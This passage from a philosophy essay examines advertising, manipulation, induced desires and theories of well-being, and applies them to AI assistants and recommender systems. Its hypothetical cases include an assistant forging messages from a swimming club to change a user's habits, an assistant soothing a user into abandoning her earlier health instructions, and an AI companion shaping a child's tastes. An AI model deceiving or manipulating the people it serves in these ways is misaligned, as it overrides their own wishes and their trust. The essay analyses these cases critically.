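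Arrington tentatively concludes that advertising can violate autonomy but does not often do so. Crisp thinks it does so much damage that he recommends a worldwide ban on persuasive advertising for one year, to see how much we would miss it. They disagree partly about how well these techniques work. Both mention a report that a cinema sold more ice cream after flashing advertisements on the screen too briefly for the audience to notice. According to Aylsworth, all attempts to replicate this have failed, and the original researcher has been accused of faking his data.

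### Manipulation that a person would accept

Aylsworth agrees with Crisp about most advertising but thinks the standard argument applies to too many cases. He imagines a woman who has tried everything to quit smoking and asks a hypnotist for help. The hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear, and Aylsworth finds it implausible that this undermines her autonomy. He proposes a test from the philosopher John Christman, which looks at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Their reflection must also be minimally rational, uninhibited and free of self-deception.

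Aylsworth uses Christman's test to distinguish between two users of social media. Maya's news sites exploit her unconscious fears to sell her things she does not need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he would like to read more diverse views, but he mostly sticks to a few partisan outlets. The site then shows him advertisements that subtly suggest reading widely will give him more sex appeal, and he begins to do so. Both cases are wrong on the standard argument. They differ on Christman's test, because Maya would reject the process if she understood it, while Ricardo might accept it. Aylsworth notes that Crisp's own position is compatible with this distinction, since what Crisp objects to is manipulation "for no good reason".

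In another version of Samantha's case, a social media site asks her which desires she wants to lose, and she mentions smoking. The site then shows her advertisements that associate smoking with low social status, and she buys nicotine patches and quits. Aylsworth says this arguably makes her more autonomous, because she has lost a desire she did not want to have. If so, external manipulation can sometimes increase a person's autonomy.

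This is plausible as far as the result goes, but the site has a weaker defence than the hypnotist. Samantha agreed to hypnosis, but she told the site only what she wanted to change, so it had to guess whether she would accept its method. Aylsworth acknowledges that someone like Ricardo might reject such a method, and he claims only that some people could accept it. A company that relies on what its users *would* accept has an incentive to guess in its own favour, even though it could often ask them.

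### When the persuader can hold a conversation

Hayek's claim that no producer can determine what a particular consumer wants is less secure if the producer can talk to her. A conversational AI can find out what one person cares about and adapt to it. If she talks to it often and in private, competing sellers and her neighbours' example may also influence her less. This strengthens Galbraith's premise that producers create the wants they satisfy, but doesn't establish it, since no experiment has yet shown an AI causing a lasting change in final desires. Adapting to someone also doesn't in itself wrong her, since a good friend's advice is personal too. Holmen's *Is It Getting Too Personal?* (2023) rejects the main reasons for thinking that personalised advertising is worse for autonomy than generic advertising. Still, an influence that is already objectionable is more worrying when adaptation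 makes it work on more people.

An AI's ability to adapt also makes it harder to defend it on the grounds that it only takes a chance on persuading someone. If it can ask what is holding a person back and deal with each obstacle, it comes closer to supplying every missing condition for the action it is promoting. But Arrington's definition of control also requires an intention, and Alice's assistant could have learned to soothe her without anyone intending it. It would then be unclear whether anyone had controlled her by his definition, even if the effect on her was the same.

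An AI's ability to answer objections partly helps its defenders. Alice can ask her assistant why it recommends something and weigh its reasons, which she cannot do with an advertisement's picture of a surfer. Crisp's complaint about hidden considerations does not apply if the assistant persuades her with honest reasons, but it does if flattery persuades her and she mistakenly attributes her decision to the reasons. Arrington counts an impulsive buyer as free if a good reason against buying would have stopped him. That standard may be too easy to meet when the buyer is talking to an AI. An AI with an answer to every objection can talk him out of each such reason, and if some of the answers are false, he may still believe he has weighed the matter properly.

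The older arguments change most when people end up wanting the AI itself. An AI companion can create a desire for its company and satisfy it in the same conversation, which is an especially direct form of Galbraith's dependence effect. Arrington's evidence from repeat purchases is also weaker here. Buying the same lipstick again is a fairly good sign that one likes it, but returning to a companion may only show that the last conversation strengthened the desire to return, as smoking a cigarette can strengthen the desire for another. Some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the AI more while liking it less, and a company that counted only repeat visits could mistake them for satisfied customers.

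None of this supports Galbraith's premise that a want must be original to be urgent. Hayek's reply applies equally well whether someone learned to love Trollope from an AI assistant or a schoolteacher. Crisp's premise that people want not to be manipulated without their knowledge is also unaffected, since it doesn't depend on who is persuading them. Christman's test stays the same too, but a company has less excuse for guessing the answer, because its assistant can ask people what kinds of influence they would accept.

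## Whether meeting an induced desire makes a person better off

Galbraith doubted that anyone gains when a producer creates a want and then meets it. The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being seems to imply that someone does. The argument is short:

1. A desire is satisfied when the thing it is a desire for is the case.
2. How a desire arose is no part of what it is a desire for.
3. Each satisfied desire adds to a person's well-being.
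4. So satisfying an induced desire makes a person better off.

Premise 1 only defines satisfaction, and Premise 2 holds for most desires. The man whose assistant forged messages from a swimming club wants to swim, and when he swims he has what he wants. There are a few exceptions, such as a woman who wants to find a religious faith by her own reflection. If a chatbot flatters her into one, that desire goes unsatisfied however devout she becomes, but only because she cares how she came to her faith.

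Amending the theory to exclude desires with the wrong sort of cause would avoid the conclusion, but it goes too far. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a desire to own an accordion, and his sister, who knows nothing about the hypnosis, buys him one for his birthday. It seems clear that she has done something good for him. Under the amended theory, though, her present would satisfy no desire that mattered to his well-being.

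Premise 3 needs more care. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that he meets a stranger who seems to be dying, and that he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowledge. It isn't plausible that the cure makes Parfit's life go better. He therefore considers the Success Theory, a version of the theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, thinks this excludes too much, since a fan's life seems to go better when her team wins. This dispute makes little difference here, because most of the desires that advertisers and AI systems might induce, such as those for lipstick, fast food or an AI companion, are about the person's own life.

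The greater difficulty is the word "adds". Having the accordion is better for the man than wanting one and not having it, but this doesn't show that he is better off than if he had never met the hypnotist. The sister satisfied a desire that already existed, while the hypnotist created one that was going to be satisfied. The argument shows that the hypnotist also benefited him only if premise 3 means that gaining a satisfied desire is better than never having had the desire. Most of the disagreement about induced desires and well-being concerns this stronger claim.

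### Parfit's addictive drug

The best-known counterexample to the stronger claim is Parfit's addictive drug. He proposes to inject you with it and tells you that this will make your life go better. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. This needn't worry you, because he will give you a lifetime supply. The injections are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

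Parfit uses this addiction case against what he calls *summative* theories, which assign a positive number to each satisfied desire and a negative number to each frustrated one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and add them up. You would probably prefer not to be an addict, but your continuing regret would be mild, since the only inconvenience is carrying the drug around. Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 10 and your daily wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 2. Each day then adds 10 − 2 = 8, so on a summative theory you are 2,920 points better off after a year. Parfit finds it implausible that you have gained anything.

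Parfit shows that we can't ignore the cravings just because you would rather not have them. A person in agony very strongly wants not to be in that state. She would rather not have this desire, because if she didn't dislike the state it wouldn't be painful. If unwanted desires didn't count, agony would not be bad for her. A person's second-order desires may help to show which of her desires are her own, as Arrington thought, but they are a poor guide to which desires matter for her well-being.

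Heathwood, who defends a summative theory, doubts that Parfit's case is possible. You want the injection very much, know that it is happening, and want it to continue, so it is hard to imagine that you would feel no pleasure at all. Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, even implies that the injections are pleasant. If they are, the drug begins to resemble morning coffee. A friend who introduces you to a harmless food that you come to crave every day hasn't wronged or harmed you. Heathwood also thinks that the word "addiction" distorts our judgement, because psychologists define addiction partly by the distress or harm it causes, and Parfit's case includes neither.

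This is a strong reply if wanting and pleasure always go together. But the gambler who no longer enjoys the machines still wants to play them, and we can imagine the morning craving being similar. Heathwood believes that desire and pleasure are connected in only one sense of "desire". A defender of the summative theory could therefore count only desires that involve finding something attractive and leave out mere compulsions. That would exclude the craving for the drug, and also a user's compulsion to keep returning to a companion app that no longer appeals to her. However, this test depends on what a desire is like for the person, so an induced desire that involved real attraction would still count in full.

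### Desires about one's life as a whole

Parfit prefers another solution, which is to count only *global* desires, meaning desires about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. In the drug case, your only global desires are to avoid becoming an addict and, later, to stop being one. On his view, the morning cravings do not count because you have already taken them into account in forming your preference about the addiction. Since both of your global desires are frustrated, the drug makes your life worse.

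The distinction is hard to draw exactly. Heathwood points out that the desire to become a philosopher is about as large as people's desires get, yet it isn't about one's whole life. If it counts because a career is a part of life that one can consider as a whole, then the desire for tomorrow's injection might count too, because one can also consider the injection as a whole.

In his second argument for global theories, Parfit compares fifty years of great happiness, love and achievement with a very long life that is always only just worth living and contains a few small pleasures a day. On a summative theory, the second life is better if it is long enough, which Parfit doesn't believe. Products that create hundreds of small desires, such as the desire for one more round of a game, raise the same problem. On a summative theory, satisfying enough of these desires could outweigh everything a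 person most wanted to do with her life.

Heathwood argues that we should accept the conclusion about the drab life. A life twice as long as the fifty-year one, with each year 95% as good, seems better because it contains 1.9 times as much good overall. Doubling the length again, with the same proportional reduction in the quality of each year, gives a better life still. After ninety such steps, each year is about a hundredth as good as a year in the first life, yet every life in the series seemed better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last life is better than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain where the argument goes wrong, which is difficult. The summative theory is therefore defensible, but it implies that a long enough series of phone games could be better than a marriage, which is also hard to believe.

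Global theories have a different problem with induced desires, because someone can induce a global desire too. Suppose Parfit's drug also makes you glad to be an addict, so that you come to regard the morning injection as the centre of a good life. You will then prefer the addicted life if you take the drug and a life without addiction if you don't. Parfit's verdict on the original drug relied on your preferring a life without addiction in both cases, so his reasoning doesn't apply to this one.

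Parfit discusses how to compare alternatives when a person would prefer whichever one she chose. He imagines choosing between an evening reading *King Lear* and a party, and being glad of either choice. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read *King Lear*, he thinks reading gives him the better evening. If we treat the stronger drug the same way, making you an enthusiastic addict benefits you, provided your enthusiasm is greater than your present attachment to being free.

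People influence one another's global desires. Heathwood's example of an irrational global desire is an aversion to innocent pleasures that comes from a severe religious upbringing. Alice's first request to her assistant, for help living more healthily, also expressed something like a global desire. If the assistant persuaded her that an easy life was worth more than a long one, there would be no objection to the fast food on a global theory. Satisfying induced cravings is less likely to count as a benefit on a global theory than on a summative one, but it can still count as one if someone also changes what the person wants from her life as a whole.

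### Satisfying desires and creating them

The political philosopher Brian Barry suggested a more direct way to resist the stronger version of premise 3. He thought the natural idea behind the desire-satisfaction theory is that it is good for people to get what they already want. On this view, we should favour satisfying existing desires but be neutral about creating new desires that are then satisfied. A similar view about population holds that we should make people happy but have no reason to create happy people.

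Barry's idea explains why the drug does you no good. It is also consistent with the point that desires and beliefs have opposite directions of fit. If we are supposed to change the world to match our desires, giving someone desires that the world already matches seems like cheating.

But it is hard to be neutral about every new desire. Heathwood describes someone who has no interest in an unfamiliar cuisine but would eat it eagerly if he tried it. Getting him to try it seems to be a favour, partly because it gives him a new appetite. Someone who has stopped caring about anything seems to be missing something, even if none of his desires is frustrated. An early death seems bad for a newborn baby partly because of everything she would have come to want and get, although she has no desires yet about her future.

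The sharpest version of the neutral view is *antifrustrationism*, which the philosopher Christoph Fehige defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and a frustrated preference is worse than either. He asks whether we have really done a woman called Kate a favour if we paint the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and give her a pill that makes her wish it were red. The philosopher Peter Singer compares the view to a ledger in which a new desire is a debit, and satisfying it only cancels the debt.

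Antifrustrationism has plausible implications in the accordion case. The sister benefits her brother because she satisfies a desire that would otherwise be frustrated, while the hypnotist does not benefit him because the hypnotist created the desire. These conclusions don't require excluding any desire because of its origin.

If satisfaction can only bring a life back to zero, as antifrustrationism holds, then a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for a person than never having existed. A life with a single frustrated desire is worse than that, however good the rest of it is. Fehige accepts this, but few people will agree with him. The man who loves the new cuisine has also gained nothing, unless it relieves some desire he already had, such as a wish to be less bored. Antifrustrationism is especially awkward when applied to a system that changes desires, because it gives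 the system no reason to create desires but a good reason to remove any that are hard to satisfy. An assistant could fully meet this standard by leaving its user with no desires at all.

One could keep Barry's idea and avoid this pessimism by counting satisfied desires as good, except for desires whose existence depends on the choice in question. Kate will wish the tree were red only if we give her the pill, so her wish doesn't count when we decide whether to give it to her. A young man who doesn't yet care about retirement will want money in old age whether or not he saves, so that desire does count. This rule is better than counting only the desires a person has now, which would imply that saving does nothing for him. The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposes something like this rule as an account of what a person has reason to do for her own sake. He accepts that getting new satisfied desires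 can leave her better off, but denies that this gives her a reason to get them.

Dorsey's main example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and could become one. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking it would be imprudent. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, replies that Faith has equally good reason to take the pill, and that in general people do as well for themselves by changing their desires to fit the world as by changing the world to fit their desires. He finds it paradoxical to say that prudence could forbid what would make a person best off. He suspects the example misleads us because most of us distrust mind-altering pills, Faith's ambition is an old one, and being an astronaut looks like the greater achievement.

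To remove these features, Heathwood describes a man called Riesen who has to paint his house white or grey. Riesen prefers white now, but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it for longer. He will be permanently happy with whichever colour he picks. On Dorsey's account he should choose white now, because he would prefer grey only if he kept thinking. Heathwood replies that it makes no difference which colour Riesen chooses. This seems right, but the example may remove too much. Riesen has almost no attachment to white, whereas Faith has wanted to go into space for years. Someone who thinks that new desires can't make up for abandoned ones probably has deep attachments like hers in mind.

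Heathwood's last example concerns Steven, who lives in North Dakota and is so depressed that he doesn't care what the weather is like. Two drugs would cure him. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He will stay in North Dakota either way, so he should clearly take Drug C. Dorsey has trouble explaining why, because his view doesn't count preferences that depend on the choice being made, and both of these depend on which drug Steven takes.

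This is a good objection to Dorsey, but it doesn't show that creating a satisfied desire is good. Drug W would give Steven a frustrated desire, so antifrustrationism also implies that he should avoid the drug. To find out whether satisfied desires are worth creating, we would need to compare Drug C with a third drug that cured him and left him indifferent to the weather. It is much less clear that Drug C would be better for him than this third drug.

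### Replacing a person's attachments

Most of the new desires discussed so far add to a person's old ones, but the philosopher Richard Arneson describes a pill that replaces the old ones. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easier to get, so more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime.

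Made-up numbers for the strength of his desires over a lifetime show how the theories differ. Suppose he wants to stay married to Sam (10), keep his friends (8) and write a philosophy book of lasting importance (6). Without the pill, he will keep Sam and his friends, but the book will fail. With the pill, he will abandon all three and acquire desires for television and sermons with a combined strength of 40, all of which will be satisfied.

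| | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| His existing desires | 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 | −10 − 8 − 6 = −24 |
| The new desires | none | +40 |
| Total view (count everything) | 12 | 16 |
| Existing desires only | 12 | −24 |
| Antifrustrationism | −6 | −24 |

The total view favours taking the pill, even after counting everything Arneson gives up as a loss. Doubling the strength of his love for Sam would reverse the result, but doubling the strength of the new desires as well would restore it. John Rawls objected that theories of this kind treat people as "bare persons", who are ready to give up any attachment or loyalty when another would bring more satisfaction.

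The figures assume that Arneson's old desires still count after the pill has removed them. If they don't, the pill does even better on the total view, by 40 to 12. It is still worse on a view that counts only existing desires, because the total for the desires he has now would fall from 12 to zero. But it would now be better on antifrustrationism, because Arneson has one frustrated desire without the pill, for the book, and none with it. Whether lost desires still count depends on how to weigh earlier desires against later ones, and Fehige's principle that satisfied desires add nothing does not settle that.

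People who oppose the pill on behalf of Arneson's existing desires hold a *preference-affecting* view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for preferences that someone has or will have anyway. They can still say that people make mistakes about their own good. For example, a man who spends all his savings at thirty neglects desires that he will have at seventy. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never want the sermons, so no desire for them goes unmet. He has no reason to make sacrifices now for desires that he can decline to have.

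This reply is persuasive about the pill, but it makes ordinary changes of taste harder to explain. Parents encourage their children to take up new interests and think they are doing them good. A defender can answer that children already want to have fun and make friends, and that a child who comes to love the violin was probably already disposed to enjoy it. The parents would then be helping her discover what she likes, which is close to what Russell calls a preference update. But most people are also disposed to enjoy some things they would be better off never trying. And if dispositions count, it is hard to tell whether an AI has brought out a taste or implanted one.

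On one intermediate view, we would count new desires at half their strength, which would lower the pill's score to −24 + 20 = −4 and favour keeping the attachments. This explains why a small gain doesn't justify giving up a marriage, but it doesn't rule out the pill, since new desires with a strength of 100 would still outweigh the loss.

Heathwood accepts the total view's verdict but would refuse the offer. In his version, an eccentric billionaire would give you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now, together with a "complacency pill" that gradually makes you want them. Heathwood believes he would be better off in this new life, but says he wouldn't even contemplate choosing it. He doesn't think this makes him irrational, because he agrees with Parfit that a rational person may have aims other than his own good. He leaves open what would make the refusal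 rational. His position is consistent, but less reassuring when someone else makes the choice. If the new life is better for you, then anyone who wants to benefit you, including an assistant designed to do so, has some reason to slip you the pill, and any objection to that would have to appeal to something other than your well-being.

### The desire not to be manipulated

The theory may itself support part of that objection. Most people want not to be deceived or manipulated, and according to the Success Theory, it is bad for a person if this desire is frustrated, even if she never finds out. In Parfit's example, if he strongly wants other people not to deceive him and they do, his life goes worse even though he believes they are honest. On a theory concerned only with how his life feels from the inside, the deception would not make it worse.

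A desire-satisfaction theorist can therefore object that, by forging messages from a swimming club, the assistant frustrated another of the man's desires, his desire not to be lied to. She can say this without claiming that the desire to swim is defective or that satisfying it is worthless. Crisp used the desire not to be manipulated to argue that advertising violates autonomy. Here it counts as one more desire that can be satisfied or frustrated, so manipulation can be a harm even on a theory that gives no weight to where desires come from.

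How serious the harm is depends on how the theory combines desires. On a summative theory, thirty years of swimming every morning could easily outweigh the man's wish for honesty, just as the cravings for the drug outweigh the wish not to be an addict. A global theory is likely to give that wish more importance, because wanting not to live under a deception is a desire about one's life as a whole, but his enthusiasm for his new life might still be stronger. On either theory, the deception can count as a loss to him, but not necessarily a greater one than his gains.

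An assistant that could change his taste for drink might also be able to change his desire not to be manipulated. Suppose it first made him stop minding manipulation and only then began to forge the messages. The forgeries would frustrate no desire he still had. The theorist can still object to the first step, because the man did mind manipulation while the assistant was removing that desire. But this may be a single frustrated desire at the start of a long and contented life.

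She could also say that he originally wanted nobody ever to manipulate him, even at times when he no longer had that desire. Parfit argues that his desire to be a successful parent can be frustrated after his death, because he wants to have been one whether or not he is alive to know it. If a desire of that kind still counts after death, perhaps it also still counts after manipulation removes it. But a dead parent never changed his mind, and we don't usually think that a grown woman is worse off because she never became the ballerina she wanted to be at six. This reply therefore needs an account of which abandoned desires still matter.

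The hardest case is a person who never had the desire not to be manipulated, such as a girl whose AI companion has shaped her tastes since infancy and who has never minded this and never will. If manipulation is bad for people only because they don't want it, then it isn't bad for her. Some desire theorists would ask what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly, but then the answer depends on how we define those conditions.

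An *objective list* theory gives a simpler answer, that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated. He thinks that on the Success Theory, deception is bad for people because they want not to be deceived, whereas on an objective list theory, they want not to be deceived because it is bad for them. The two theories give the same verdict while everyone has this desire, but they can give different verdicts once somebody can remove it. Many people will feel that the girl has lost something, which supports the objective list theory. That support is limited, because they may instead be feeling that her companion wronged her, and it is possible to wrong a person without making her worse off.

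Parfit ends with a theory that combines the two approaches. Perhaps it is good for a person to have knowledge, love, rational activity and the experience of beauty while strongly wanting them, and either part may have little or no value without the other. On this theory, inducing a desire can do a great deal of good, because a pupil gets little from poetry until she wants to read it. This would explain why Hayek was right about literature without implying that Parfit's drug is good for you. It would also count against Arneson's pill, unless sermons and television are as worthwhile as what they replace. But the theory needs a list of worthwhile things, and people drawn to the desire-satisfaction theory often didn't want anyone else to write that list for them.

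### Whether recommender systems can appeal to preference satisfaction

These disputes affect the usual justification for recommender systems. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe a dominant account in the research literature, on which these systems estimate what users prefer and use the estimates to recommend items that are good for them. They point out that this account assumes a theory of well-being, on which people do well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. They argue that the justification is defective because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on outdated economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

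A platform that defends itself in this way has to infer preferences from clicks, and then benefit from satisfied preferences. The earlier evidence about wanting and liking gives one reason to doubt the first inference, since people can keep choosing something they like less and less. The second is doubtful when the platform helped create the preferences. Suppose a video site gives someone a taste for celebrity gossip in March and satisfies it every day in April. The site is then giving her what she wants, as the sister did with the accordion. But to claim that she is better off than if she had never used the site, the platform needs the stronger version of premise 3, or some other reason to think the taste is good for her.

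The platform may still have a defence. She may enjoy the gossip or have more to talk about with her friends, and a platform that introduces people to music they come to love could make a similar defence with more confidence. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the standard justification fails, but many recommendations may still be good for people. A defence based on enjoyment or friendship requires evidence of them, and the number of videos someone watches is weak evidence of either. Khosrowi and Beck outline a research programme across several disciplines to give recommender systems a coherent theory of welfare.

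## Judging a change by the desires before it or after it

Before he takes Arneson's pill, a man thinks a life of sermons and television would be much worse than the one he has, and afterwards he thinks it is much better. We can't settle whether the change was good for him by asking him, because his answer depends on when we ask.

Ordinary changes raise the same problem. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who has been offered jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. The conservation job allows some self-direction and the police job almost none, so with her present values she would find police work frustrating. But people tend to adopt the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come to care more about conformity, and the job will then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now. Her present values favour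 conservation, while the values she would have as a police officer favour the police. Neither set is neutral, because in choosing a job she is also choosing between them.

Sometimes a person will regret either choice. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, could write the novel she has been planning for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the similar case of someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he does not. Bykvist describes the difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable.

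Second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones, as Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. So Aneri may not be able to solve the problem by asking which values she would prefer to have. A police officer who values conformity, for example, may also be glad that she does.

### Why this is hard for desire-satisfaction theories

On a theory that counts health among the good things in life, we can compare Alice before and after the soothing by looking at her health. On the desire-satisfaction theory, we can judge only by her desires, which the soothing changed. *The Desire Machine* presents this difficulty as a dilemma. The machine in the title alters a person's brain so that she wants everything that happens.

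If we judge a change in desires by the desires a person had before it, nearly every change would be a mistake, including the changes by which a five-year-old becomes an adult. Someone who wants coffee in the morning is more likely to get it if she keeps wanting it, because people pursue what they want. Losing that desire is therefore a setback by her present desires, and the same is true of almost any other desire.

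Now suppose we judge by the desires she has afterwards. If she could come to want either a trip to Mars or an afternoon of woodworking, she would favour whichever desire she ended up with, so the obvious way to choose between them is to pick the one that is easier to satisfy. But if desires are better the easier they are to satisfy, the best are those the world already satisfies, and she should enter the machine. She would then approve of everything, including every injustice, and never try to change any of it.

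The first half of this dilemma is weaker than the second. Someone who wants coffee tomorrow usually wants it on the assumption that she will still like coffee, so if she stops liking it, nothing she cared about has gone wrong. Earlier desires count against a change only if they don't depend on the person continuing to have them. For example, a parent wants her child to be safe even if she herself were to stop caring. Judging by earlier desires is therefore less conservative than it looks, though it still counts against a change of mind in a child who wants to become an astronaut even if she later loses interest.

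Another test is whether a change makes a person's desires more coherent, starting from the ones she has. This rules out the machine, which replaces her desires instead of developing them. *The Desire Machine* objects that an adult's desires are not simply a more coherent version of a child's, and that a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. The test would also show only that she ought not to enter the machine, since her life inside it would still be better on the desire-satisfaction theory. The paper therefore proposes that satisfying a desire benefits her more when its object is more worth wanting. Like Parfit's combined theory, this makes how well her life goes depend on more than her desires.

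### The case for each standpoint

A helper has a particular reason to go by a person's earlier desires, because those are the ones the person asked it to serve. When Alice made her first request, she did not yet want the assistant to support a diet of fast food. If it may replace her instructions with those of the person it has helped her become, she gains little by instructing it.

The case for following the earlier desires is especially strong when the later ones will not last. Pettigrew describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he logs on, he will want to stay for thirty. After he logs off, he will again think five would have been best. Most people side with his earlier preference, which is his settled one. Similarly, the assistant should probably refuse Alice if her desire for fast food comes and goes with her lunch break, but her first request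 has much less authority if she has wanted to live this way for ten years.

The later desires belong to the person who has to live with the result. One of Pettigrew's examples is Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so it would be silly to buy it because of his present tastes. But Erik will lose his taste for rollercoasters whatever he does. That makes it easier to defer to his later self than to Alice's later self, whose preferences were partly shaped by the assistant.

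It also matters what the earlier desire was about. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who prefers adventure when young and quiet when old, and lives accordingly. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, puts numbers on how much he values each part of his life at each age:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | +10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | +7 |

On the view that Moreno attributes to Bykvist, the man's well-being in each period depends only on how he feels about that period at the time, which gives 10 for his youth and 7 for his old age. Moreno objects that if the young man really minds that he will one day live quietly, he is worse off in his youth, and his score for those years should be 10 − 5 = 5. She suspects that we overlook this because such attitudes are usually hypothetical. A young man who loves grapes wants some now, but he doesn't care whether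 he will be eating them at eighty.

This distinction helps with Alice's case, because she asked the assistant to refuse her *future* requests and so had a desire about the period in which it gave in. If she had only said that she disliked unhealthy food, her dislike would give her no complaint against a later self who enjoyed it. On Moreno's view, her desire about the later period counts towards how well off she was when she gave that instruction, but it doesn't follow that it outweighs what she wants later.

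### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew's solution is to give weight to both standpoints. He treats a person as a collective of selves that exist at different times and may have different values. The present self makes the decisions, but makes them on behalf of the whole collective, as the head of an organisation might decide for members who disagree. To value a possible future, the present self averages how much each self in that future values it:

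value of an outcome = (present self's weight × present self's value) + (later self's weight × later self's value)

The weights add up to one, and a full calculation also gives some weight to past selves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies this to a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He now slightly prefers to remain child-free, but if he adopts, he will love being a parent.

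| | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 8 |
| Later, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| Later, if he doesn't adopt | 12 | 8 |

Suppose he gives his present self three times as much weight as his later self. Becoming a parent is then worth (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. Remaining child-free is worth 12 under any weighting, because his values would never change. So he should adopt, although he currently prefers not to.

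The method can also go against what both selves prefer. In another version, the man values parenthood at 128 and child-free life at 120. Becoming a parent would make him value his life much less, at 12, but he would value the child-free alternative even less, at 8. He therefore prefers adopting both before and after the change. Yet parenthood scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, against 120 for staying as he is. This seems right, since a slight regret is better than a life he would hardly value. It also shows that judging the change requires knowing how much each self would value the life it would be living, as well as which option it prefers.

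Pettigrew thinks a person must give at least some weight to the values of each of their past, present and future selves, unless they find those values morally abhorrent. They might have to give more weight to a past self whose sacrifices they benefit from, or to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. Beyond that, the person is free to favour the selves they identify with most, or to treat them all alike.

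### Objections to the weighting

These rules leave the weights largely open. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* considers Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew says he should commit, because he is closer to his present self than to his future one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning she should commit to the portraits, which seems wrong. Pettigrew's theory allows giving more weight to morally better values, but then much of the guidance comes from outside the theory. Burri recommends the book anyway, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

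A small weight can also decide the result. In the first adoption example, adoption wins even if the later self gets only slightly more than a thirtieth of the total weight. That may be reasonable for parenthood. But giving the later self a fixed share has the same weakness as counting new desires at half their strength, because an assistant could still make the later enthusiasm strong enough to outweigh the present self's objections. Love of television is not morally abhorrent, so Arneson could not give his later self zero weight on that ground. Averaging works best when nobody with an interest in the result controls how strongly the later self will feel.

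The numbers for different selves also may not measure the same thing. A *utility scale* records the order of a person's preferences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but its units are arbitrary. Dividing all the adoptive father's numbers by 40 would leave his preferences unchanged, with parenthood at 3.2 and child-free life at 0.1. The average for parenthood would then be (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 3.2) = 6.8, which is less than the 12 for child-free life, so the recommendation would reverse. Pettigrew therefore needs a way to put both selves on one scale, and he devotes a chapter of his book to finding one.

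Pettigrew also concedes that the recommendation can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose someone is deciding whether to adopt. His later self would value an adoption that goes well at 10 and one that goes badly at −10, and would be 90% sure that it would go well, so his later self would value adoption as a whole at 8. His present self thinks the chances are even. If he enters good and bad adoptions into the calculation separately and uses his present probabilities, his later self's values average zero. Pettigrew replies that there is one correct level of detail for describing outcomes. The finer description seems better here, because the coarser one counts the later self's optimism as a difference in values.

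### When a person cannot know what she would value

All these calculations assume that the man knows how much he would value being a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul disputes this assumption in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). On her account, an experience is *epistemically* transformative if a person can learn what it is like, and so how much she values living through it, only by having it. It is *personally* transformative if it changes what she values. Becoming a parent is often both. If so, a childless woman cannot work out the expected value of having a child, and ordinary decision theory gives her no basis for choosing or declining to have one.

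Paul suggests that a person can still choose a new life, such as becoming a parent, because she wants to discover what it is like and who she will become, or refuse it because she doesn't. Choosing a change of values can therefore be rational on Paul's view, but only if the choice isn't based on a forecast of how good the new life will be.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that hearing from parents what parenthood is like would not make her choice rational, even if an AI collected the experiences of thousands of them. He assumes an ideal AI that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so his argument does not depend on the faults of current models.

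One problem is that suitable data may not exist. Parents' utilities have no common scale, and if parents rate parenthood from 1 to 7 instead, they may mean different things by a 6. The system also can't infer the value of parenthood from people's choices, since on Paul's view they didn't know which option was better when they chose.

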